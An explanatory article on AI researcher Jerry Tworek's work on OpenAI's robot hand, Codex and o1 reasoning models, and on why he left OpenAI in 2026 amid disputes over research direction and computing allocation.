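# Jerry Tworek's departure from OpenAI and the case for AI that learns from failure

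## Who is Jerry Tworek, and what are reasoning models?

Jerry Tworek is an AI researcher from Poland who worked from 2019 to January 2026 at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. He led the research behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering it. He was a vice president of research when he left to pursue work he considered hard to do there, and he then founded the company Core Automation. Tworek argues that AI systems, including the kind he helped build at OpenAI, must learn from their own failures before anyone should call them generally intelligent.

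### From trading to a robot hand

Tworek studied applied mathematics at the University of Warsaw and finished a master's degree in 2013, according to The Org's *Jerry Tworek*, an unsigned career profile. After internships at Google and JP Morgan, he became a quantitative researcher at Independent View, where he developed investment strategies. TrendForce's *OpenAI Loses Key Reasoning Leader Jerry Tworek* (2026), relaying the Chinese outlet QBitai, reports that he spent five years in Amsterdam developing strategies for trading futures, and that this work led to his interest in reinforcement learning. The chapter list for The MAD Podcast's interview with him, *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025), includes the heading "Dropping out of School", which seems to conflict with the account of his degree. He may have dropped out of a later course, but neither profile mentions one.

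Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019. Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), a podcast episode recorded just after he left, puts the staff at about thirty people when he arrived. That figure looks low, since the robotics team alone had 18 authors on a paper that October.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to control a five-fingered robot hand by reinforcement learning. The network makes attempts, a program scores them, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input, to favour whatever scored well. Practising on a real hand would have taken far too long, so the network practised entirely in a computer simulation. No simulation matches reality exactly, so the team varied the simulated physics (the size and mass of the cube, the strength of gravity) and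 widened the variation automatically as training went on. Learning to cope with many slightly inaccurate simulations gave the network a fair chance of controlling the real hand.

In ten trials on the real hand, the best network completed a sequence of 15 face rotations 60% of the time and the full 26, about the hardest case for a cube, 20% of the time. Those trials used a cube with internal sensors that reported the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the rates fell to 20% and zero. Existing software worked out the solution, and the hand only had to carry out the moves. Bob McGrew, who helped set the project's direction, later recalled in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that they "spent years solving one specific problem".

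According to the paper, Tworek built the simulated cube, worked with two colleagues to improve the automatic variation, and was one of seven people who contributed to the reinforcement learning set-up. Wojciech Zaremba led the team. In *Jerry Tworek's Homepage*, which survives as a copy, Tworek claims "one of core breakthroughs" in the project but doesn't specify which. The simulated cube is a plausible candidate, because the network never used a real one during training.

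The robot hand adapted to its circumstances during a trial, but it did so entirely in temporary memory, and the next trial started from the same weights as the last. This finding bears directly on what Tworek argues today. The temporary memory was the network's internal state, which kept a kind of short-term record of the current trial. Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials with the weights held fixed and timed how long the hand took to flip the cube over. Flips eventually settled at roughly four seconds each, and the first took about 1.6 seconds longer. When the researchers wiped the internal state partway through, the flips slowed down again and then recovered. When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined.

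### Codex, and what a language model keeps

Language models have the same division between what lasts and what does not. Most of the leading ones are transformers, a neural network design published in 2017. A transformer takes in text as a series of pieces, each a word or part of a word. At each of its many layers, it combines information about every piece with information from the pieces before it, and its weights determine which earlier pieces matter and what to take from them. The last layer produces a probability for every piece that might come next. The model picks one of these pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

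The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a computer feeds the network text from a very large collection, compares its prediction at each point with what the writer wrote, and adjusts the weights to make the real continuation slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, the network has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of mathematics, since these help with prediction. The developer then usually trains the model further in narrower ways before releasing it. After release, the weights normally stay fixed.

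What a user types goes into the context, the text the model can read while it works. Context changes the model's answers without changing its weights. Someone who corrects a chatbot's mistake will usually get better answers for the rest of that conversation, but the mistake can return in a new conversation unless software has saved the correction and added it to the new context. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists this among the limitations that GPT-4 shares with its predecessors: the model "has a limited context window, and does not learn from experience".

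Tworek's first large contribution to language models was Codex, which wrote computer programs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) took models from OpenAI's GPT family, with up to 12 billion weights, and trained them further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. To test Codex, they wrote 164 programming problems by hand, each with an average of 7.7 automatic tests that check a program's output. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first try, while GPT-3, which had no special training on code, solved none. With a hundred attempts per problem, Codex wrote at least one program that passed all the tests for 70.2% of the problems.

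The arithmetic behind that jump matters for everything that follows. For each problem the researchers generated $n = 200$ programs, counted the number $c$ that passed, and calculated the chance that a random batch of $k$ programs contains at least one that works:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that all $k$ programs come from the failures. If only one program in 200 works, the model scores 0.5% on that problem with one attempt and 50% with a hundred. Codex had exactly these odds on one of the paper's sample problems, unscrambling a string of letters. A model that rarely produces a correct program can therefore still solve a problem if it gets enough attempts and something can recognise the correct one. Automatic tests do that very well. A variant named Codex-S solved 77.5% of the problems when the tests picked the winner from a hundred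 attempts, and 44.5% when the researchers picked the program to which the model assigned the highest average probability.

Tworek is listed second of the paper's 58 authors and is one of six marked as equal contributors. His homepage calls him "the primary contributor" to the Codex models and "one of the primary contributors" to the paper. The author list supports the second, more modest description. He also writes that he carried out every stage of the research behind GitHub Copilot, the programming assistant that Codex first powered, and trained its model. The paper confirms that a version of Codex powered Copilot but does not name who trained it, so that claim relies on his own account.

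Press accounts of Tworek's work differ most from the record on GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI reasoning chief Jerry Tworek quits after 7 years*, writes that he became a vice president in 2022, "managing products like ChatGPT and the GPT-4 models". But OpenAI (2022) listed him without a role among the 87 people it thanked when it launched ChatGPT. Tworek's own account is narrower and more believable. He says his team's research on writing code made both systems better at programming. He adds that he led the work that connected ChatGPT to outside services and to a tool for running code, in March 2023.

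ChatGPT was trained with reinforcement learning, but its score was based on human preferences. People ranked several replies to the same message, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and its predictions served as the score. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that this training had "no source of truth". A reply that only sounded right could score as well as one that was right. Codex's programs could be checked with tests, but the results were used only to measure the model, not to train it. Reasoning models came from combining the two methods, using the results of objective checks as the score in reinforcement learning.

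### One problem through the training of a reasoning model

OpenAI internally called the project Q* (pronounced "Q-star") and later Strawberry before it became o1, according to Core Memory and The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. Noam Brown, one of the o1 researchers, told the investment firm Sequoia Capital that the work took years and that "a lot of that research didn't actually pan out".

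OpenAI has described the training only in general terms. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), an outside study that tested o1, noted that the exact details were not public. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), an attempt to work out how to reproduce o1, divides the job into four parts: a capable starting model, a way to reward it, a search for solutions, and learning from what the search finds. The example below follows that outline in its simplest form, and the real procedure is surely more elaborate.

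An example problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both. There are 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5. Both groups include the 66 multiples of 15, so we subtract 66 from each, and the answer is 333 + 200 − 132 = 401.

The starting model has already been through pretraining, so it can make a reasonable attempt. It writes out its working step by step, in what researchers call a chain of thought, and finishes with a number. It picks each piece of text at random, using probabilities it has calculated, so eight attempts at the same problem will come out differently. Suppose three reach 401, three get 467 because they subtract the overlap once instead of twice, and two get 533 because they don't subtract it at all.

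A simple program now compares each final number with the stored answer, and nobody reads the working. The program gives 1 to the three correct attempts and 0 to the five others.

The average score is 3/8, or 0.375. Subtracting it from each attempt's own score gives +0.625 for a correct attempt and −0.375 for an incorrect one. The training program then adjusts the weights in this direction:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} (r_i - \bar{r})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

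Here $x$ is the problem, $y_i$ is the full text of attempt $i$, $r_i$ is its score and $\bar{r}$ is the average score. $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with its current weights $\theta$, would write exactly that text, and $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest. The update makes everything written in the three successful attempts slightly more likely and everything in the five failures slightly less likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a well-known method of this kind, GRPO, which also scales the differences from the average score by how widely the scores vary.

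One such adjustment hardly changes anything, but developers repeat it over a very large number of problems. The model gradually picks up habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as trying a small case first or rechecking a step that looks suspicious, without anyone having to write them down. OpenAI reports that o1 learned in this way to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try a different approach when the first was not working.

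The method assigns credit crudely. An attempt with two errors that cancel out gets full credit, and training reinforces both errors, while an argument that is correct until a slip in the last addition gets none. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method also needs an answer to check against, which is why mathematics and programming came first.

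Once training is over, o1's weights stop changing, as they do in any other released language model. When a user gives o1 a problem, its chain of thought goes into the context, where it may try one method, find the flaw and switch to another. This is a real form of learning from failure, much like the robot hand adjusting to its broken joint, and it also ends when the task does.

### What o1 could do, and who made it

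In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, the company's leading general model at the time. On the day it was published, the public could use only an earlier version of o1, called o1-preview, and there was a large difference between the two versions of o1 on mathematics.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics for top US high-school students), one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
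| AIME 2024, most common answer of 64 attempts | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH (competition problems), one attempt | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming), rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| Codeforces, percentile among human competitors | 11th | 62nd | 89th |
| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science questions), one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |

(In the body of the same announcement OpenAI gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12%, or 1.8 problems out of 15. The 9.3% comes from its appendix.)

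The two AIME rows show what the training added. GPT-4o gained only four percentage points from 64 attempts and a vote, and still fell far short of a single attempt by o1. That attempt could be long, because OpenAI allowed o1 its maximum thinking time in these tests, so the two models did not use equal amounts of computing. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. This was the commercially important discovery, because it gave AI companies a second way, besides more pretraining, to turn computing power into better models.

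As with Codex, making many attempts helped o1 because a correct program was often among them. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' rules. With 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points and placed in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

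The gains were uneven. On GPQA, o1 scored 92.8% in physics, up from GPT-4o's 59.5%, but only 69.2% in biology, up from 61.6%. People who compared answers without knowing which model had written them preferred o1-preview for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some ordinary writing tasks. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* reported "only modest scores". Panda's article credits Tworek's models with "Ph.D.-level performance" in science. OpenAI did report that o1 beat experts with doctorates on GPQA, but warned that this did not make the model more capable than a PhD in all respects.

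It is fair to say that Tworek led the work on o1. OpenAI's list of contributors names seven leaders of the reasoning research, and only Tworek's name has the word "overall" beside it. The list also includes 21 "foundational contributors", among them Brown and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and well over a hundred other researchers. The title "Father of Reasoning Models", which TrendForce repeats from the Chinese press, credits one person with work that a large group did over several years.

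His role in the later models is less clear. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* places him in the core group behind both o1 and o3, and says the last team he ran was "Reasoning Models". The credits for o3, which OpenAI (2025) released that April, include him in a long alphabetical list that doesn't give roles. TrendForce repeats a report that he led the deployment of GPT-5. On his homepage, Tworek says only that GPT-5's reasoning model is "heavily based on o3", and in the MAD Podcast interview he described GPT-5 as roughly version 3.1 of the same thing. By that account, the decisive steps were o1, which he saw as a demonstration that was good at puzzles, and o3, which made the approach useful by adding tools.

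For o3, OpenAI used about ten times as much computing power, both for training and for the model's thinking time, and performance kept rising. It also used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to search the web or run a program. With a Python interpreter, o3 solved 98.4% of the 2025 AIME problems on the first attempt, though OpenAI cautioned against comparing that figure with scores from models without such help. By December 2026, reasoning models were often completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, with its model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of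 a proof, certified the result a day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

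## Why did Tworek leave OpenAI?

Tworek left while the method he had helped develop was still improving. He said he wanted to do research that was hard to do at OpenAI. Unnamed sources told WIRED that the company had sided with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in a dispute with Tworek over the direction of research. The two accounts are fairly consistent. It is less clear whether OpenAI was short of computing power for the work Tworek wanted to do, or whether the people allocating it thought other ideas were more promising.

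### The memo and the first reports

Tworek announced his departure on 5 January 2026, first in a memo to colleagues and then in a post on X, according to Wang's *OpenAI loses key research leader Jerry Tworek after seven-year tenure*. The press mostly quoted his wish to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". Inshorts' *OpenAI's RL VP quits to do research* gives the rest of the sentence, in which he calls OpenAI "a special company and a special place in world". Reports that left out this praise made the memo look more like a complaint than it was.

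In the passages the press quoted, Tworek doesn't specify the research or why it was "hard." A project can be hard because the company won't pay for it, because senior colleagues expect it to fail, or because it needs help from several teams that have other work to do.

Reporters offered their own interpretations. The Decoder took the line as a "not-so-subtle dig" at chief executive Sam Altman's focus on products and revenue, although it doesn't mention Altman, products or revenue. Panda reported on 7 January that Tworek's plans did not fit OpenAI's current priorities and that he had found the decision emotionally difficult. It also noted that other OpenAI researchers had recently left for rivals. TrendForce, relaying the Chinese outlet 36Kr, placed him in a long series of departures that began with Dario Amodei, who left to start Anthropic, but Amodei's reasons for leaving are not evidence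 of Tworek's.

Tworek had not said where he was going. In August, Axios (2026) described Core Automation, the company he later founded, as a developer of continual learning models. Continual learning means learning from new experience over time while keeping what was learned before.

### What Tworek said on the record

A few days after the announcement, Tworek recorded an interview with the podcast Core Memory, which released it on 22 January. According to Core Memory's description of the episode, he had struggled to continue "high-risk, pioneering work" at OpenAI because, in his view, the company was becoming more conservative. The Decoder published an edited report of the conversation that explains what he meant.

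Tworek first points to competition, which forces an AI company to keep showing that its models are among the best. Otherwise, it may lose users and struggle to justify its spending on GPUs, the chips that train and run the models. A project that might produce nothing for two years does not help with that. According to The Decoder, Tworek wanted to do risky, fundamental research that is no longer possible at a company where measures such as user growth come first.

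He also blamed OpenAI's organisational structure. Teams have defined responsibilities, and research that cuts across them is difficult, so the structure ends up determining what people can study. This would be a particular problem for someone with Tworek's interests, because a new way for models to learn could affect the design of the network, its pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows, and a large laboratory will often have separate teams for these. OpenAI had about 500 people in research by December 2025, compared with a few dozen employees in total in 2019.

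Tworek also mentioned pay, which he called "pretty crazy these days". He argued that researchers who earn that much don't want to risk their jobs, so they choose projects that will show results soon. This can't explain why he left, though it may explain why his colleagues were cautious.

He named two lines of research that he might pursue. One was new architectures, network designs that would replace the transformer or differ greatly from it. The other was continual learning, which he considered one of the last things missing before artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities. Both reflected a change in how he saw his own work. He had once expected that scaling up reinforcement learning, the method behind o1, would lead directly to AGI, but by January 2026 he thought it had turned out less powerful than that. This view would give him a reason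 to look for something else even if OpenAI treated him well.

The interview is the best evidence we have of Tworek's motives, since he was speaking for himself. It is weaker evidence of what happened inside OpenAI, because he stayed vague when the hosts asked about specific problems there. He suggested only that departures are sometimes symptoms of deeper issues. When asked about advertising in ChatGPT, he replied, "It's a business strategy, and I work on training models." The Decoder took this as support for rumours of a rift between research and product development, but it is at least as plausible that he was politely declining to discuss the subject.

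He also had an interest in telling this story, because the claim that large companies can no longer take scientific risks is a good argument for funding a new company. That doesn't make it false, and the memo already contained a short version of it.

### The dispute with Jakub Pachocki

The claim that Tworek lost an internal argument comes from Maxwell Zeff's January report for WIRED. Techmeme, a site that collects technology headlines, summarizes the report in *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving*. According to unnamed sources, Tworek left after OpenAI took Pachocki's side "in a dispute over its research direction". Readers can't judge how close these sources were to the events or whose side they were on, but the claim is specific and goes well beyond anything in the memo or in The Decoder's report of the interview.

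Pachocki was in a position to win such an argument. He joined OpenAI in early 2017, two years before Tworek, and became chief scientist on 14 May 2024, when OpenAI (2024) announced the departure of his predecessor, Ilya Sutskever. He also helps decide who gets computing power. Five weeks before Tworek left, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told Core Memory in *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that every one to two months he and Pachocki go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. The allocation of computing power follows the ranking, partly to make the priorities clear to everyone.

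Chen said that people try all sorts of backroom deals to get more GPUs, and that the hardest decision is to tell someone "this is a project that we just can't fund right now". He was speaking generally, before Tworek left, but his comments show that a vice president who wanted to take research in a new direction would have needed a high place in a ranking that Pachocki helped draw up.

The Financial Times offered a more commercial explanation in February, which TechBriefly summarises in *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026). The newspaper spoke to ten current and former employees and reported that senior people were leaving as OpenAI moved resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. Ten sources are a good number for this kind of investigation. But the report also covered an economist and a safety researcher, whose work had little to do with new architectures,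 and a company-wide trend may not explain every departure.

Pachocki addressed the scientific question publicly on 9 April in an interview on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026). Tworek had appeared on the same podcast in January. The host said that new laboratories were starting up to work on continual learning and that some people had left OpenAI to pursue it. The host did not name anyone, but Tworek fits the description.

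According to the edited transcript that The Transcript Desk published under the same title, Pachocki replied that the movement left him "a little confused". He agreed that continual learning was the goal, but thought OpenAI was already working towards it, because language models can learn from what is in their context. He said this had been the exciting thing about them since GPT-3, and that the purpose of reinforcement learning was to make them better at it.

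The two men use the same term for different things. Suppose a model spends a week working on a company's software and finds that one of the tests fails for an odd reason. Under Pachocki's approach, the model can keep this discovery in its context and use it for the rest of the job, and further training will make future models better at doing so. Tworek points out that people have no separate mode for learning and learn all the time while doing other things. If a model worked this way, the discovery would change the model itself and remain available after the context was gone.

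The difference affects what to fund. If learning in context is enough, then more pretraining and more reinforcement learning will also produce better continual learning, and a separate project with a new architecture looks unnecessary. If it isn't enough, the main programme could keep improving for years without solving continual learning. When the host asked whether scaling up the existing methods was the single best path, Pachocki said that it was how OpenAI had made the most progress so far, and that more ideas were certainly needed.

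| Account | Explanation | Source | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo, 5 January | The research was hard to do at OpenAI | Tworek, in writing | Strong on his motive, but gives no cause |
| Core Memory interview, 22 January | Caution, competition and fixed team responsibilities | Tworek, on the record | Strong on his opinions, but one side only |
| WIRED, January | OpenAI sided with Pachocki over research direction | Unnamed sources | Moderate, since the public views of both men fit it |
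| Financial Times, February | Resources went from long-term research to ChatGPT | Ten current and former employees | Moderate for the company, weaker for Tworek's case |
| Pachocki interview, 9 April | Existing methods already lead towards continual learning | Pachocki, on the record | Strong on his scientific view, but he does not discuss Tworek |

### Disagreement or shortage?

A shortage of resources and a scientific disagreement would have needed different solutions. If everyone at OpenAI thought Tworek's research was promising but the company had too few GPUs, another data centre would have solved the problem. But OpenAI would have used the new GPUs for something else if Pachocki thought the research was unlikely to work. Responsibility also depends on which explanation is right. If ChatGPT caused the shortage, commerce crowded out science, whereas a disagreement between two experienced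 researchers, one of whom will turn out to be wrong, is an ordinary event in science.

Both explanations can hold at once, and a little arithmetic shows how. Say that a laboratory funds a project when

$$\frac{pV}{c} \geq \lambda$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the project works, $V$ is its value if it does, $c$ is the computing power it needs, and $\lambda$ is the value one unit of computing power would produce in its best alternative use. A shortage raises $\lambda$, because more good projects compete for each unit. A scientific disagreement is about $p$, or sometimes $V$.

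Suppose a project needs 10 units of computing power and would be worth 100 if it worked. Its champion gives it a 20% chance of working, so he expects a return of 2 per unit of computing power. A sceptical colleague gives it 5% and expects 0.5. If computing power is so plentiful that the best alternative use returns only 0.3, both would fund the project despite their disagreement. If it is so scarce that the best alternative returns 3, both would refuse. If the best alternative returns 1, the champion would go ahead and the sceptic would not. The project then goes unfunded because of both the disagreement and the shortage, and removing either would have saved it.

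OpenAI was probably in that middle range in 2025. It had enormous computing power, but Chen still described turning projects down. The two men's public statements also suggest that they would have estimated a new architecture's chances quite differently.

The shortage may have been partly a scientific choice. Pachocki said in April that OpenAI explicitly reserves a large part of its computing power for the methods that scale best, meaning those that keep improving as they receive more of it. He conceded that this is not always the most efficient split, since the same GPUs could speed up many smaller projects a little. But he argued that a laboratory that spreads itself too thin may fail to do the things that matter most. All other projects have to compete for what is left, which in the terms above means a higher $\lambda$. Pachocki called this a discipline that OpenAI had started keeping,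 but he didn't say when it started, so it may have come too late to affect Tworek.

The questions Pachocki uses to set priorities would also count against an unfamiliar idea. He asks whether OpenAI understands the method, whether it will scale, and whether the company can build on it later. These questions are sensible and keep a laboratory from wasting a lot of money. But while transformers have years of results behind them, nobody can answer the questions well for a new architecture until someone has spent a fair amount of computing power on it.

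Tworek's own career offers a good objection to the idea that OpenAI had become too cautious for this kind of work. Chen recalled that OpenAI's bet on reasoning models, made more than two years before the interview, was "very unpopular" because the existing methods were working well and people saw no need for another. The company went ahead anyway, and Tworek led much of the work. Pachocki, too, had made reasoning a priority when OpenAI planned its reinforcement learning. Neither Chen nor Pachocki was against risky research as such, and the obstacle in 2026 may have been this particular risk.

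Still, Pachocki's description of OpenAI in April supports part of what Tworek had said about caution. Pachocki said that a research leader would normally try not to focus too much on the models' immediate quality, but that models were now doing so much of the research that their quality would help determine how fast everything else moved. He felt a great urgency to improve them soon, which Tworek would call conservative, though Pachocki's reason for it was scientific.

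Tworek's next move also suggests that he left mainly because of disagreement, not a shortage of computing power. OpenAI has far more computing power than any new company can buy, so if his only problem had been the total supply, leaving would have made it worse. Founding a company let him decide what its computing power was for. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, the company is working on new learning algorithms and on architectures meant to scale better than transformers, which is close to what he described in January. This evidence is limited, though, because the share of OpenAI's computing power he could have used may have been small. Core Automation was trying to raise up to $500 million by August, which suggests his plans required a lot of computing power.

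## Did OpenAI cut back its long-term research?

OpenAI spent about two and a half times as much on research and development in 2025 as in 2024. But employees complained that the company put language models first, and that people working on other things struggled to get enough computing power to test their ideas. The evidence for this is fairly good, though most of it comes from anonymous sources.

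### What employees described

The most detailed account is the Financial Times investigation of February 2026, available in full as The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing "credits" to start a project. Several people close to the company said executives had recently often refused requests from researchers who did not work on large language models, or had given them too little to validate their research. Too little computing power can be almost as bad as none, because an idea that only works at a large scale will look like a failure in a small experiment, and that result may count against it when the researchers next apply.

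The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected because executives considered their work less relevant to ChatGPT. One person said that OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the past year. A former senior employee said there was some willingness in theory to support other research, but in practice "you always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets".

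All ten sources supported the claim of a general shift towards ChatGPT's language models, several people described the refused requests, and only one mentioned the projects that ended. A person familiar with the company's research ambitions complained that OpenAI was treating language models as an engineering problem, but added that it was getting "really big gains from doing that".

The newspaper named three people who had left over the change in strategy: Tworek, Andrea Vallone and Tom Cunningham. Only Tworek's case is clearly about resources for exploratory research. People close to him said that, before the stand-off with Pachocki, OpenAI's leaders had rejected his requests for more computing power and staff.

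Vallone led research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in mental distress, and joined Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to the chatbot. Her difficulty came from ChatGPT's success, and more computing power for unusual research would not obviously have helped.

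Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025. In a farewell message quoted by TechBriefly, he described a "growing tension" between rigorous analysis and promoting the company. That is a serious complaint about the independence of OpenAI's economic research, but it has little to do with how OpenAI allocates its GPUs. The three departures together suggest a company under commercial pressure, but only one of them is evidence that OpenAI took resources away from long-term science.

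### The "code red"

The pressure became public in December 2025, when chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Google had just released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude was getting much better at writing code. Goldman (2025) noted that Google had declared its own code red three years earlier because of ChatGPT. OpenAI's lasted eight weeks, according to *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025).

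The code red probably strengthened an existing preference rather than creating it. Tworek left about five weeks into it, but Cunningham had left months before, and an emergency that began in December cannot explain why projects ended earlier in the year.

The alarm also contrasts with what Chen was saying at the time. In *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, an interview recorded a few days after Gemini 3 came out, he warned against getting caught up in competition. He said a company can always release a small update that puts it ahead for a few weeks, but finding the next major method matters much more. He also said OpenAI already had internal models as good as Gemini 3. The interview came out on 1 December, the same week as news of the code red.

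Chen and Altman may both have been sincere, since an emergency effort on a product can proceed without affecting a research programme. But product and research work can often use the same people and chips. A former employee told the Financial Times that companies in this race have to concentrate on "what you know best". Tworek gave a similar explanation of why OpenAI had become cautious.

### Chen's reply and the spending figures

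Chen rejected the newspaper's account. He said long-term, foundational research remained central to OpenAI and still made up "the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of bottom-up projects on questions beyond any single product. He argued that putting models into use strengthens the science because researchers get feedback sooner and have to be more rigorous. He also said OpenAI had never been more confident in its long-term plan to build an automated researcher.

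Outsiders can partly check the first of these claims. The research group Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing from press reports of documents that the company had shown to investors. The reports listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research. The research figure was only one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion, which brought research and development, including training, to $5 billion of a $6.8 billion total, or 74%. Without that adjustment, the share would be 69%. The documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the last months of the year.

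In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent 9.6% of the $5 billion, or roughly $500 million, on the final training runs of models it released. The estimate depends heavily on GPT-4.5, a large model for which Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days of training and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With the highest value for each, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the R&D total.

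This agrees with what Chen told Core Memory in December, that more computing power goes into exploration than into training "the actual artifact". But not all of the other 90% is long-term research. It covers experiments at different scales, the generation of artificial training data, models that never come out, and tests of which ideas to use in the next release. Checking that an upcoming model will train properly, for example, is R&D, but it is hardly the kind of work that Tworek said was in danger.

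Final training runs also took a low share of spending at other companies. Denain and Wu found 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. Developing any large model seems to take a lot of experimentation, so OpenAI's low share is poor evidence that it is unusually devoted to fundamental science. Denain and Wu also warn that they measured spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final training run does, so they would make up a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

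For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference. The share for research had therefore fallen from around three-quarters to around half. But the total had grown enormously, from the equivalent of 386,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2024 to about 1.7 million a year later. If we call that a fourfold increase, the computing power for R&D grew by a factor of about

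$$\frac{0.50 \times 4}{0.74} \approx 2.7$$

This estimate is rough, because the 2024 share is a share of spending and the chip counts describe the end of each year, but the company's accounts show a similar pattern. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's R&D spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, more than its revenue in either year. The cost of revenue, which includes running the models for customers, grew slightly faster, from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion. Research therefore got much more money, while serving users took a growing share of the chips.

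Chen's wording is also hard to take literally given the 2025 figures. If R&D used only about half of OpenAI's computing power, and that half included preparing and training the next models, long-term research could hardly have used most of the total. He probably meant most of the computing power available to the research organisation. That claim would be plausible, but no published figure separates long-term research from work on the next release.

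### How both sides could be right

Chen distinguished long-term research from work on particular products, while the former employees distinguished language models from everything else. Chen would count a project to make language models reason reliably for a week as long-term research, but someone trying to get chips for a completely different kind of model would see it as more of the language-model work that OpenAI already favoured.

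An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a company's research computing grows from 100 units to 250 in a year, in line with the growth in OpenAI's R&D spending, and that the company divides it like this:

| Type of work (invented figures) | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term research on language models | 50 | 150 |
| Long-term research on anything else | 15 | 10 |
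| Experiments for the next release | 25 | 65 |
| Final training runs | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 250 |

Long-term research takes 65% of the total in the first year and 64% in the second, so the head of research can truthfully tell a newspaper that it still accounts for the majority. But the share for people who work on anything other than language models drops from 15% to 4%. They have a third less computing power than the year before, even though the company has two and a half times as much to give out, so they can also truthfully say that the company is abandoning them.

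Tworek's case only partly fits this division. He had spent years on language models, and continual learning would be useful in ChatGPT, but he wanted to change the method. People familiar with the dispute told the Financial Times that Pachocki considered the existing architecture more promising, so even a researcher at the centre of the main programme could have trouble getting resources for an alternative.

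This also limits what Chen's "hundreds of bottom-up projects" can prove. Most of them could be variations on one approach, and the number doesn't show how much computing power each received.

### What OpenAI did in 2026

OpenAI then concentrated its resources further. In a June 2026 interview, Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Chen said the company was directing computing power more from the top, with large blocks for a small number of major bets, "say three to five bets from each org". He described three top-level areas of work: pretraining, reinforcement learning, and alignment and post-training, which shape a model's behaviour after pretraining. If each area counts as one org, that would make nine to fifteen main bets.

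Managers also get flexible pools of computing power for projects they believe in. This could help an unusual idea, since a researcher has to convince one manager instead of the whole leadership. Chen said that some core parts of OpenAI's research plan had started with a single researcher who had strong evidence. But a pool big enough for a first experiment may be much too small for later ones. The three areas also keep the kind of boundary between teams that Tworek had complained about.

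When the interviewer asked whether the field needed completely new bets, Chen replied that there were some, "but probably not that many", because models would soon be able to do much of the research themselves. He thought that only ideas that would produce results before then were worth a large human effort now, and that little time was left, although OpenAI was still trying some fairly significant new ideas.

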